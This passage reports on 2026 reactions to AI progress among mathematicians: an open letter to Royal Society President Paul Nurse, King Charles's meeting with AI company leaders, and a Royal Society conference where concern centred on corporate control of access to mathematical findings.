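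On 16 September, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Society wrote to its President, Paul Nurse, urging the Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency. Nurse had succeeded Rees in 2010 and now holds the office again. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), and Luckhurst reports that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the appeal.

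In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the signatories stressed that none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies", so they offered independence as well as eminence. As mathematicians, they could also judge AI's progress at first hand, having watched the leading models go in three months from the level of a strong student to solving open research problems. But they have no more special expertise than a cosmologist on whether that progress threatens "humanity and civilisation".

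Gioino (2026) reports in *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* that King Charles summoned leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to Scotland the same week to discuss how to keep AI under human control. Few executives refuse an invitation from a king, even though he has neither scientific rank nor political power.

A conference followed at the Royal Society on 29 October. About 300 people filled the room and at least 700 more took part online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) describes it as a response to recent events in mathematics, a much narrower subject than the future of civilisation. Ben Green, one of the conveners, spoke of a possible golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat".

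Much of the worry was about who would control the new tools. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, feared that companies would keep fundamental knowledge behind paywalls, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), which relays a report in *The Observer*. He contrasted the companies with CERN, where a research board with scientific advisers decides who may use the collider. The participants issued no joint statement and set no date for further talks with the companies.
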